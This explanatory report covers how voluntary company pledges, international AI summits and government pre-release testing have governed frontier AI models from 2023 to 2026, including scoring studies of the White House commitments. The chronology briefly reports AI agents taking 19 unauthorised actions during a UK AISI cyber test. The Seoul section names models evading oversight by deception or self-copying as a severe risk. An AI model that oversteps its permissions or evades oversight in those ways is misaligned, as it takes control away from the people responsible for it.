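# Voluntary commitments, summits and government testing of frontier AI models

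## What non-binding instruments are and what they could change in a model

Since 2023 governments have dealt with the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models mainly through non-binding instruments: pledges by companies, declarations at summits, agreements that let public bodies test models, and draft rules that no legislature or agency has adopted. None of these carries a legal penalty of its own. Binding law also exists but is patchy. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, noted that the European Union, California and New York regulate the development of such models while the US federal government does not. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI, from oversight of sentencing software to medical-device regulation. He included companies' voluntary commitments because in practice they govern the most capable systems,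 though he judged their institutional design the weakest of the six.

Whether such instruments alter anything in the models themselves is a question of fact, and answering it takes some vocabulary.

### The models and their parts

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. It can write text and software, reason through problems and power "agents", which are programs that operate other software with little supervision. In May 2026 Sexton counted seven frontier models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4.

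Such a list goes out of date within months, so every instrument needs a threshold for which models it covers, and these thresholds differ. The EU's AI Act bases its threshold on the computation used in training and sets it at 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). California and New York set theirs ten times higher. A fixed threshold becomes outdated as models advance. According to Sexton, at least 30 models had passed the EU's by June 2025, and many of those were no longer near the frontier. The companies that made pledges at the White House in July 2023 used a moving threshold instead, covering only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order issued in June, uses a model's skill at cyberattack and defence, measured against a threshold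 that officials set through a classified process.

Training a model produces its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Whoever has the weights can run and alter the model. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the fact sheet for the July 2023 pledges, described weights as "the most essential part of an AI system". Some developers guard their weights closely, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

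Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and account rules meant to stop a model from being misused or causing harm. A developer might train a model to refuse questions about growing a pathogen, use a second model to detect and block dangerous conversations, and close the accounts of people who keep trying to misuse the model. Many of these safeguards are separate from the model's weights, so a developer can strengthen them without retraining the model, and someone who downloads an open model's weights can run it without them.

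Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not a release follows. Pre-deployment testing means testing before the developer releases the model to customers or the public, so staff may already have been using the model for some time when testing begins.

### Four kinds of instrument

In a company pledge, or voluntary commitment, a developer publicly promises to do something that no law requires, usually after negotiating the wording with a government. The pledges seven companies made at the White House in July 2023 included publishing a report on every significant new model within their scope, covering its limitations and the safety tests the company had run. California's SB 53, a statute, also requires transparency reports with risk assessments, and these might look much like the reports promised in the pledges. But California can take a company to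 court for failing to publish one, whereas the White House could only criticize a company that broke its pledge. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that the pledges did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

A declaration between states affects models less directly than a developer's own pledge. It records what governments jointly believe or intend, and developers are not parties to it. Rishi Sunak's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given a week before Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, set the goal of a first international statement on the nature of the risks of AI. No company can break such a statement. A treaty would bind the states that ratified it, and their legislatures could then pass laws that apply to companies. A declaration has to work indirectly,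 for instance by giving governments an occasion to found a testing body or collect pledges from developers.

Testing agreements give a public body access to a model, often before release. The two main bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. UK AISI says its work on safeguards is meant to improve governments' understanding of the risks and to help developers secure their systems. Testing is voluntary, so the company decides which models to hand over, for how long, and what to do about the findings. AISI and CAISI can report a dangerous flaw and recommend a remedy, but they lack the powers of a statutory regulator. Rost's account of medical AI describes how the US Food and Drug Administration can recall a device, order a change to its label or withdraw permission to sell it.

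A draft rule, however strict, does not bind companies until a legislature passes it or an agency issues it in final form. It can still have effects, because companies prepare for rules they expect, though they may stop preparing if the draft fails. Some instruments are voluntary but tied to binding law. For example, companies choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, but the duties it helps them meet are binding under the AI Act.

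### Five points at which something can change

A non-binding instrument could make a difference at five stages: training a model, using it inside the company, building safeguards, releasing it, and deciding afterwards who may keep using it and on what terms. These stages overlap, and work on safeguards in particular continues long after release.

Training largely determines what a model can do. A government could ask a developer to leave hazardous biology out of the training data, or to shrink or postpone a training run. The companies made no such promises in the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), the full text of their July 2023 pledges. They tied their testing to "major public releases", by which time training is mostly over.

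Internal use matters more than it did in 2023 because models now do much of the developers' own work. Sexton reported that AI had written nearly all the code of two agent products, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex. An instrument could affect what a model may access inside the company, who monitors it and who can access its weights. The 2023 signatories promised to limit access to unreleased weights to staff whose jobs required it. Outsiders can see less of internal use than of any other stage, so changes to it are the hardest to prove.

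Safeguards are the easiest thing to change, and developers have been most willing to describe changes to them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) states that the company worked through more than a dozen detailed reports from UK AISI on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. Some reports led to changes in the product, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to further training of the classifiers that screen conversations.

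An instrument could change when a developer releases a model, to whom, or in what form, such as whether the developer publishes the weights. The June 2026 order invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for that period. Adding it to a schedule would be a real change, though the order does not require it.

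Later availability concerns a model already in use. The developer may withdraw it, suspend it after an incident, or limit some of its abilities to customers it has vetted. These measures work only while the developer runs the model on computers it controls, because nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model.

A new institute, policy document or completed test may lead to a change at one of the five points, but is not itself such a change. Assessing an instrument means establishing which of the five points changed and what evidence connects that change to the instrument.

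### The problem of proof

A company that promises to test its models before release, and then does so, may have planned to test them anyway, so keeping the promise doesn't show that the promise changed what the company did. The law firm Slaughter and May raised this difficulty about the 2023 pledges in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*. It said that the signatories would already test their models before release, and that the wording did not settle what the tests would involve or who would run them.

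Research has mostly measured whether companies kept their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024 and found an average of 53%. A company could have scored well for things it would have done without the pledge. A low score may reflect missing disclosure rather than missing conduct, since companies had promised to publish proof only under the commitment on public reporting. Early signatories scored better than later ones, which could mean that pledges work over time or that the companies with the largest safety teams signed first. Wang and colleagues recognised this problem and recommended that future signatories publish reports making clear whether the commitment had changed what they did.

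Better evidence has a date and a specific cause, and the clearest kind is a repair that follows a government finding. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had discovered two new security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. It seems unlikely that OpenAI was about to fix them anyway. However, the account is OpenAI's own, and the company had an interest in showing the partnership at its best. The repair was also to the product around the model, so it counts as a change in safeguards and isn't evidence about training. Somebody else might have found the holes eventually, in which case the testing only made the fix come sooner. That could still matter a good deal, because attackers were searching for the same holes.

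A delayed or narrower release would also count if the company or the officials linked it to the instrument at the time. Without that link, it proves little. In spring 2026, before the June order, Anthropic and OpenAI were already restricting their strongest models for cyber work to selected organisations so that these could patch their systems first. If the same restriction had come a few months later, observers could easily have credited it to the order. Internal emails or minutes could settle such a case. A comparison with developers who had signed nothing, or a practice that stopped when the instrument lapsed, would be less conclusive, and a company's bare statement that it has honoured its commitments would be the weakest evidence.

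The public record can also understate an instrument's effects. Developers and testers keep many findings confidential, and a developer that expects a government test may fix a fault beforehand without disclosing it. The lack of a documented change is a reason not to credit an instrument with one, but it is only weak evidence that nothing changed.

### Why governments began with promises

The first attraction of voluntary commitments was speed. The White House stressed in July 2023 that the companies were undertaking theirs "immediately". No federal statute on frontier models existed and a president cannot pass one alone, so the realistic alternative was to wait for Congress. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) described the pledges as an immediate way to address risks ahead of a longer push for legislation. The companies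 intended the commitments to last only until regulations on the same issues came into force.

In Britain the argument was more about how little was understood about AI. Sunak asked how a government could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". He said the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and he did not want them "marking their own homework". He planned to build expertise inside the state, beginning with £100 million for a taskforce and then the institute that became AISI. The plan needed the companies' goodwill because only they could open their models to inspection, and Sunak presented their readiness to do so as a British advantage.

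Both governments also worried that regulation could harm the industry. Sunak spoke of a presumption to encourage innovation, "not stifle it", and boasted in the same speech that the leading AI companies had chosen Britain for their European headquarters. He did not say that regulation would drive them out, but he seemed to worry that it might. President Trump's order of June 2026 opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation", and it bars any reading of its early-access scheme as authority for mandatory licensing. Even Sexton, who wants binding federal rules, warned that under punitive oversight "industry will innovate elsewhere".

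The main objection to voluntary pledges is that they can delay the laws they are supposed to precede. A company that has made a pledge looks regulated, which eases the pressure on legislators. Wang and colleagues warned that a public commitment can create an illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. The British government accepted part of this objection early. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), quoted by Computer Weekly, ministers wrote that countries would want binding measures if voluntary ones proved "incommensurate to the risk". The law firm DAC Beachcroft reported that ministers would legislate once they were confident that it was right to do so, which let them decide when to act.

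The American record gives the objection some force. In 2023 the White House called the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". More than three years later, in September 2026, a different president obtained another set of unenforced commitments. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* called them a stopgap for federal legislation that the president opposed and on which Congress was deadlocked. That does not prove that the pledges caused the delay. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, blamed fast-moving technology and an "elusive" consensus, and the EU, California and New York all passed laws during the same years. The critics also face a problem of proof, because nobody can observe what Congress would have done without the pledges.

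### Chronology, July 2023 to December 2026

- 21 July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House; eight more join in September, and Apple in July 2024.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110; a reporting rule that officials draft under it never takes effect, and President Trump revokes the order in January 2025.
- 1–2 November 2023: Governments issue a declaration at Bletchley Park, and leading developers agree to government testing.
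- February 2024: The British government puts off binding rules for the most capable models.
- Spring 2024: UK AISI publishes its first test results and confirms that it has tested a frontier model before deployment.
- 21–22 May 2024: Companies at the Seoul summit promise to publish safety frameworks, their policies on severe risks.
- August 2024: The US AI Safety Institute, later CAISI, signs testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
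- February 2025: Governments meet in Paris; Britain and the United States do not sign the summit's declaration.
- July 2025: The EU publishes its Code of Practice for general-purpose models.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, a binding law.
- February 2026: The summit series reaches New Delhi.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs the order on voluntary early access; Google and Microsoft had agreed to give the government access a month before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.
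- 25–28 July 2026: AI agents take 19 unsanctioned actions during an AISI cyber test, as eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported.
- 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign a White House accord that Trump calls "morally binding", as reported by Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

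## The White House commitments of July 2023

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility for safe products. The White House also hosted a further meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request. By 21 July officials had a text that these four companies would sign, along with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection. The White House had also consulted 20 governments about the text, including those of Britain, Japan, Kenya and Chile. Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, commented in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the seven companies included most of the organisations able to build frontier models.

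Eight more companies signed at the White House in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. They were a more mixed group. Nvidia is best known for its chips, Scale AI for preparing data that other developers train on, and Palantir for software it sells to governments. Apple joined in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence features. Elon Musk's company xAI never appeared on any public list of signatories, and FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* could not establish whether the White House had asked it to join.

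### The eight commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitments in about three pages, under the headings of safety, security and trust.

Each signatory agreed to have its own staff and independent experts red-team its models before major public releases, which means attacking a model to find out what harm it can do. The testers would give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattack, the model's use of tools and control of physical systems, its ability to copy itself, and bias. The companies did not promise to hold a model back if the results were bad. If a company publishes its tests, outsiders can learn that they took place, but can't easily tell how hard the testers tried.

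**Information sharing.** Each company agreed to set up or join a forum for developing safety standards and sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has joined a forum, but the information members share there is usually confidential.

**Security of model weights.** The companies committed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, store them in a secure environment, restrict access to staff who need it and run a programme to detect insider threats. Outsiders cannot verify any of this without the company's help. Fist pointed out that training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars, so the companies already had good reason to protect the weights.

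**Rewards for reporting flaws.** A company would offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses in its AI systems, or extend an existing bug bounty to cover them. This commitment is among the easiest to check because a bounty has to be advertised to work, but it is hard to decide which flaws a programme must cover.

The companies committed to marking the audio and images their systems generate with watermarks or records of origin, and to building tools that recognise these marks. Outsiders can test the tools on images they generate themselves. The commitment does not cover text. Caleb Withers, also of CNAS, called this a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems mainly produced text.

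Under the **public reporting** commitment, a company would publish a report for every significant new model within scope, covering its safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Anyone can see whether a report exists, but its completeness is harder to judge because companies could withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

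In the commitment on research into societal risks, companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. The text contains no standard for judging whether a company has failed to meet this commitment.

**Help with society's greatest challenges.** The companies agreed to support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, train students and workers, and help citizens understand AI. Outsiders can count these projects, but most large technology companies already had some.

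Only the commitment on marking content requires companies to change what their products output. A company could test a model, publish a report and join a forum without changing the model. The commitment on weights could change internal access, but that is where outsiders are least able to see a difference.

### Which models fall within scope

Commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The scope clause gives the example of models stronger than any then released, and lists GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 among the released models. This limit restricts five commitments: red-teaming, model-weight security, bounties, content marking and public reporting. In CNAS's commentary, Fist noted that the pledges therefore did not cover GPT-4 or any equally or less capable model.

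Which later models the commitments covered depends on what "current" means. If it means July 2023, any model more powerful than GPT-4 is covered. That includes OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and the signatories' frontier models of 2026. As models improve, even the cheaper ones are covered. If "current" means the day of each release, a model is covered only if it is more powerful than every model already released. On that reading o1 probably qualifies, but Meta's Llama 3.3, which came out at about the same time, does not. A company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have to test or report on anything under the pledge. The list of named models fits the July 2023 reading better, but the text is ambiguous. It also includes no measure of "overall more powerful" and gives nobody the job of applying one, so each company judges for itself.

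Neither reading of the commitments covers specialised systems. That could matter, because a narrow tool can still be dangerous. Withers cited researchers who had inverted a drug-discovery model and found thousands of potential chemical weapons.

For the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) replaced the industry frontier with "the current most advanced model produced by the company". This made sense for firms such as Cohere, whose models trailed GPT-4 and which might otherwise have promised nothing about their own releases. Wang and colleagues described this as a change to the commitments' scope, but it is unclear whether the seven original companies ever accepted it. Other edits loosened the text so that the September signatories would attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and would carry out red-teaming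 and share information in ways consistent with privacy law and their contracts.

The commitments also left a gap for open-weight models. According to the fact sheet, companies would release model weights only after considering security risks, but the commitments themselves protect only proprietary and unreleased weights. Paul Scharre of CNAS called this "a gaping hole". Meta had released Llama 2 a few days before the signing, and within a day someone had posted a version without the safeguards.

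### How long the commitments last

Under the White House text, the companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" took effect. The clause does not specify a jurisdiction. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now require large developers to take some of the same steps, notably assessing risks, so a company could argue that the matching commitments have expired, at least where those laws apply. No federal regulation covers the same issues. A draft reporting rule under Executive Order 14110 never took effect, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

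The commitments "were not undone" by that revocation, as Wang and colleagues put it, because they were promises by companies and there was no presidential act to cancel. But they lost their sponsor, the Biden administration, which had said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities. The administration's texts are now on an archived website.

After the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep the pledges. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent statements about innovation, collaboration or sensible regulation that did not answer the question, and the article quoted nothing from the other seven. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals expected companies to keep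 investing in most of the same areas regardless. He may well have been right, which would mean that the work did not depend on the pledges.

Neither the Trump administration nor the signatories as a group appear to have formally ended the commitments. Trump obtained a separate accord in September 2026, and five of its six signatories had also signed Biden's.

### How the signatories scored

Wang and colleagues provide the fullest assessment of whether companies kept the commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to wording in the text. They searched what the 16 companies had themselves published by 31 December 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

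OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13%. The average is 52% in the abstract, 53.3% in the results section and 54% in the abstract of the conference version, a difference of a handful of points out of 480. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%.

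| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

The study's abstract gives a lower average for weight security, 17%, with 11 companies at zero. The difference is due to Palantir, which the researchers did not consider a frontier developer and gave all three points by default in their detailed scores. The abstract's figures leave out those points. When they are included, the average is 23% and 10 companies score zero.

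OpenAI's 25 points illustrate how the rubric works. The company got all three points for red-teaming because it had published a safety report for o1 and had a standing network of outside testers. It got all four for information sharing, through its agreement with the US AI Safety Institute and an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. It scored two out of three on weight security, having described secure research environments and controls on access to the weights, but the researchers found no evidence of an insider-threat programme. It got two points for its bug bounty and four for its watermarking work. It scored five out of seven on public reporting because it had not described o1's limitations comprehensively or set out appropriate uses. It got three out of four for societal-risk research, without the point for empowering a trust and safety team, and two out of three for society's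 challenges, where no company satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand AI.

### How far the scores reflect conduct

Some of OpenAI's points seem generous in light of other reporting. A year after the signing, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, told the news site Transformer that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues credited the company with extending the bounty to those problems, citing an OpenAI page from 2023. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had compressed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. These reports could not affect the score because the researchers excluded press reports and treated o1 as OpenAI's flagship model.

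Companies could also get no credit under the rubric for work they had done. Apple described red-teaming its models with both internal and external participants, but scored zero on all three red-teaming indicators because it had not given enough detail, including which risks the testers covered. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in one public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. All 16 companies earned a point for belonging to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. A company that documents its work well will outscore one that does the same work but discloses less, so a zero for red-teaming does not by itself show that a company broke its promise.

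Companies have their strongest case for secrecy on weight security, because a detailed account of their defences would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accepted this but pointed out that each of the three indicators had been met by at least one company. Anthropic, for instance, had disclosed that it had an insider-risk programme without revealing how it worked. That seems a fair reply, and it makes the silence of other leading developers harder to excuse. It is weaker against companies that publish their weights, because the commitment covers weights only until release. The study judged Meta by Llama 3.3, which anyone can download.

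Several later signatories fit the rubric badly because they train no frontier models. The researchers scored Scale AI on Donovan, a product for military planning, and Palantir on its software platform. They treated such cases unevenly, giving Palantir full marks for protecting weights it was not known to have but none for red-teaming. Eight companies received all four points for content marking because their main models produced no audio or images. Across the study, companies received 36 points by default in this way. Excluding those from both the points won and the points available lowers the average from 53% to just under 50% and leaves Palantir with seven points out of a possible 23.

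These faults make the ranking of individual companies uncertain, particularly in the middle, but they do not change the broad finding that, more than a year after signing, the typical company had published evidence for about half of what it had promised. Outsiders who wanted to check on progress still had to ask the companies. In December 2024, for example, the Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a policy institute at New York University, emailed Amazon's press office for a statement on the company's progress.

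### Evidence of changes to products

A few companies did report changes. Salesforce's progress update in autumn 2024 included better red-teaming and, according to FedScoop, changes that reduced toxic output in one feature. This is the most specific example on record of a signatory reporting a change in a product's behaviour as progress on its commitments. But Salesforce also had a commercial reason to make the fix, because it sells AI to businesses, which do not want toxic output. The change was also narrow, and Salesforce was far from the frontier.

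Watermarking is the other area where the pledge may have sped up companies' work. Amazon put an invisible mark in every image and video from its Nova models, Google developed a system called SynthID, and OpenAI built a tool to recognise images from DALL-E 3. Wang and colleagues found that the eight signatories whose models produced audio or images averaged 84% on this commitment, higher than on any other. However, six of the eight also sat on the steering committee of an industry coalition for labelling content, and nobody has shown what any of them would have done without the pledge.

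But the pledge apparently did not lead Microsoft or Meta to test for self-replication, one of the more dangerous capabilities on its list of risks. Stein-Perlman told Transformer that neither company seemed to test for it. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that Meta ran no specific test, though it did assess autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor. No release is known to have been delayed or cancelled because of the pledge.

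### Enforcement through consumer-protection law

The commitments set no penalty for breaking them, but a company that does so might be penalized under a general law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces it. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

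The FTC has used this power against companies that broke voluntary promises. In 2011 it accused Google of breaking its own privacy promises when it launched the social network Buzz. It brought a similar case against Facebook, which settled and then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the settlement order. A public pledge about AI could in principle fall under the same rule, particularly if a company repeated the pledge to customers but didn't keep it.

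Much of the 2023 text would be a weak basis for an FTC case. A promise to "work toward" sharing information is hard to break, and so is a general commitment to protecting children. A company could argue that the scope clause did not cover the model in question, or that it had only stated an intention. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and few consumers choose a chatbot based on how its developer stores the model weights. The strongest cases would involve a specific, visible breach, such as a company advertising watermarks that its images did not contain.

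The FTC might find it easier to act against a false claim of compliance than against a broken pledge. Wang and colleagues disputed several companies' claims of compliance. Meta, for example, counted its public documentation as information sharing, and Salesforce cited a bug bounty without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. These claims look more like generous readings of vague wording than deception. Still, the FTC can demand internal documents, so unlike outside researchers, it could find out whether a company had run the tests it described.

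Even a successful case would have limited force. For a first violation, the FTC can usually obtain an order but no fine, and financial penalties follow only if the company breaks the order. The possibility of a case also gives company lawyers a reason to keep future pledges vague. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) said that the commitments provided "some measure of accountability" until binding rules arrived. However, the FTC does not appear to have brought any case over the 2023 commitments. Its AI cases have mostly concerned ordinary sales claims, such as its 2024 case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer".

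## The government summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

While the White House collected promises from companies, Britain sought agreement among governments at a summit in Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi hosted later summits. Each summit ended with a non-binding declaration.

| Summit | Who signed | Who stayed out | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No country attending | Severe risks from frontier models |
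| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | A smaller meeting | Safety, innovation, inclusivity |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | China | Thresholds for severe risk, innovation, inclusivity |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | United States, Britain | Access, jobs, energy use |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | None of the main AI powers | Access, adoption, skills |

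### Severe risk at Bletchley Park and Seoul

The main diplomatic achievement of the Bletchley Park summit was getting both the United States and China to sign its declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) records the signatories' view that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

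They made only a mild request of developers, encouraging them to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting dangerous capabilities. The governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies suited to their own circumstances and meet again in 2024. Ministers told the UK Parliament that they had encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies in the months before the summit. Several did so that October, though a company can publish a policy without changing its practice.

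In Seoul, leaders and ministers issued separate texts, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces in full. The leaders of ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", a sign that the agenda was already widening. A larger group of ministers signed a second statement the next day. China took part in the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley Park, did not sign either, while Mexico and New Zealand joined as new signatories.

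The ministers' statement is the most specific text on risk that the four summits produced. Ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit.

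In *Our First Year*, the British institute's account of its work up to November 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote that the Seoul signatories had agreed that frontier models should not exhibit some capabilities without appropriate mitigations. That reading is generous, because the ministers had agreed to look for thresholds but had not settled what should happen to a model that crossed one. The institute was still working on specific thresholds when Ilott and Leung wrote, and the governments that signed in Paris three months later adopted none. That left thresholds to the companies, 16 of which had promised at Seoul to set their own.

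### The Bletchley understanding on testing

On the second day at Bletchley Park, a smaller group met without China, made up of the leaders of ten countries and the EU, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Sunak announced that governments and companies had agreed to test new models before release. In a press release, the UK government described this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for determining whether their models were safe.

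The published text is weaker than either description. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of next-generation models, and acknowledged that they should be tested both before and after deployment. No company promised to hand over a model, wait for the results or act on them. Governments accepted an increasing role in making sure outsiders evaluated frontier models "developed within their countries", and planned to share the results with other countries where they safely could. On a literal reading, this left the testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models mainly to the United States. Either company could have refused a British request without contradicting the statement.

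The companies may have made a firmer promise that nobody published. *Safety first?* (May 2024), a commentary by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, stated that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed before the summit to give the UK institute access to their latest models ahead of release. It also relayed press reports that three of the four major developers had not done so for their newest models. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (also May 2024) claimed "real engagement" from the leading companies on pre-deployment testing, but described only one completed case, involving an unnamed model.

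Six months later, Ilott and Leung reported that the institute had evaluated 16 models, and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it to test their most advanced systems. Hersey (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, pointed out that the institute had done this without statutory powers. But it also tested models that were already public, and Ilott and Leung did not say how many of the 16 were tested before release. They withheld some results as too sensitive to publish.

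So a year after Bletchley Park, at least three of the companies were cooperating to some extent. It is harder to judge whether the rest were keeping the understanding, partly because its published wording required little. Cooperation later became more regular, and CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* listed Microsoft and those three as sharing frontier models with the institute before deployment.

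### Access and adoption in Paris and New Delhi

France called its event the AI Action Summit and used it partly to attract investment. President Macron announced €109 billion for AI projects in France. The summit's statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI, with priorities such as narrowing the digital divide, protecting jobs and limiting energy use. Its signatories commended the work at Bletchley Park and Seoul but took on no new tasks related to severe risks. Krishnamurthy (2025) reported in *AI Action Summit* that discussion of risks had been sidelined.

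China and India signed, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The United States seems to have had the opposite concern, as Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. Adding more on security might have satisfied Britain but would not clearly have satisfied Vance.

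Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, as did China, Russia and Iran. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers, including the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Other counts range from 88, in The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), to 91, in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, probably because some governments signed late.

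The declaration commits its endorsers to little, which helps explain why so many could agree to it. They mostly "take note of" a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses that others could copy, a network of scientific institutions, and principles for retraining workers. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". The Bletchley signatories had written of catastrophic harm, while those in New Delhi noted that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important" and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

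### Did the wider agenda weaken the process?

Those who think it did can point to unfinished work. In 2024, ministers from 27 countries planned to define severe risk. Less than two years later, a much larger group of governments adopted a declaration that didn't mention it, although models had become far more capable. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's review, also found that safety was not a core theme in New Delhi. The search for investment may have made this worse. Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported a $200 billion boost alongside the declaration, and a host seeking that much investment has little reason to press technology companies on their safeguards.

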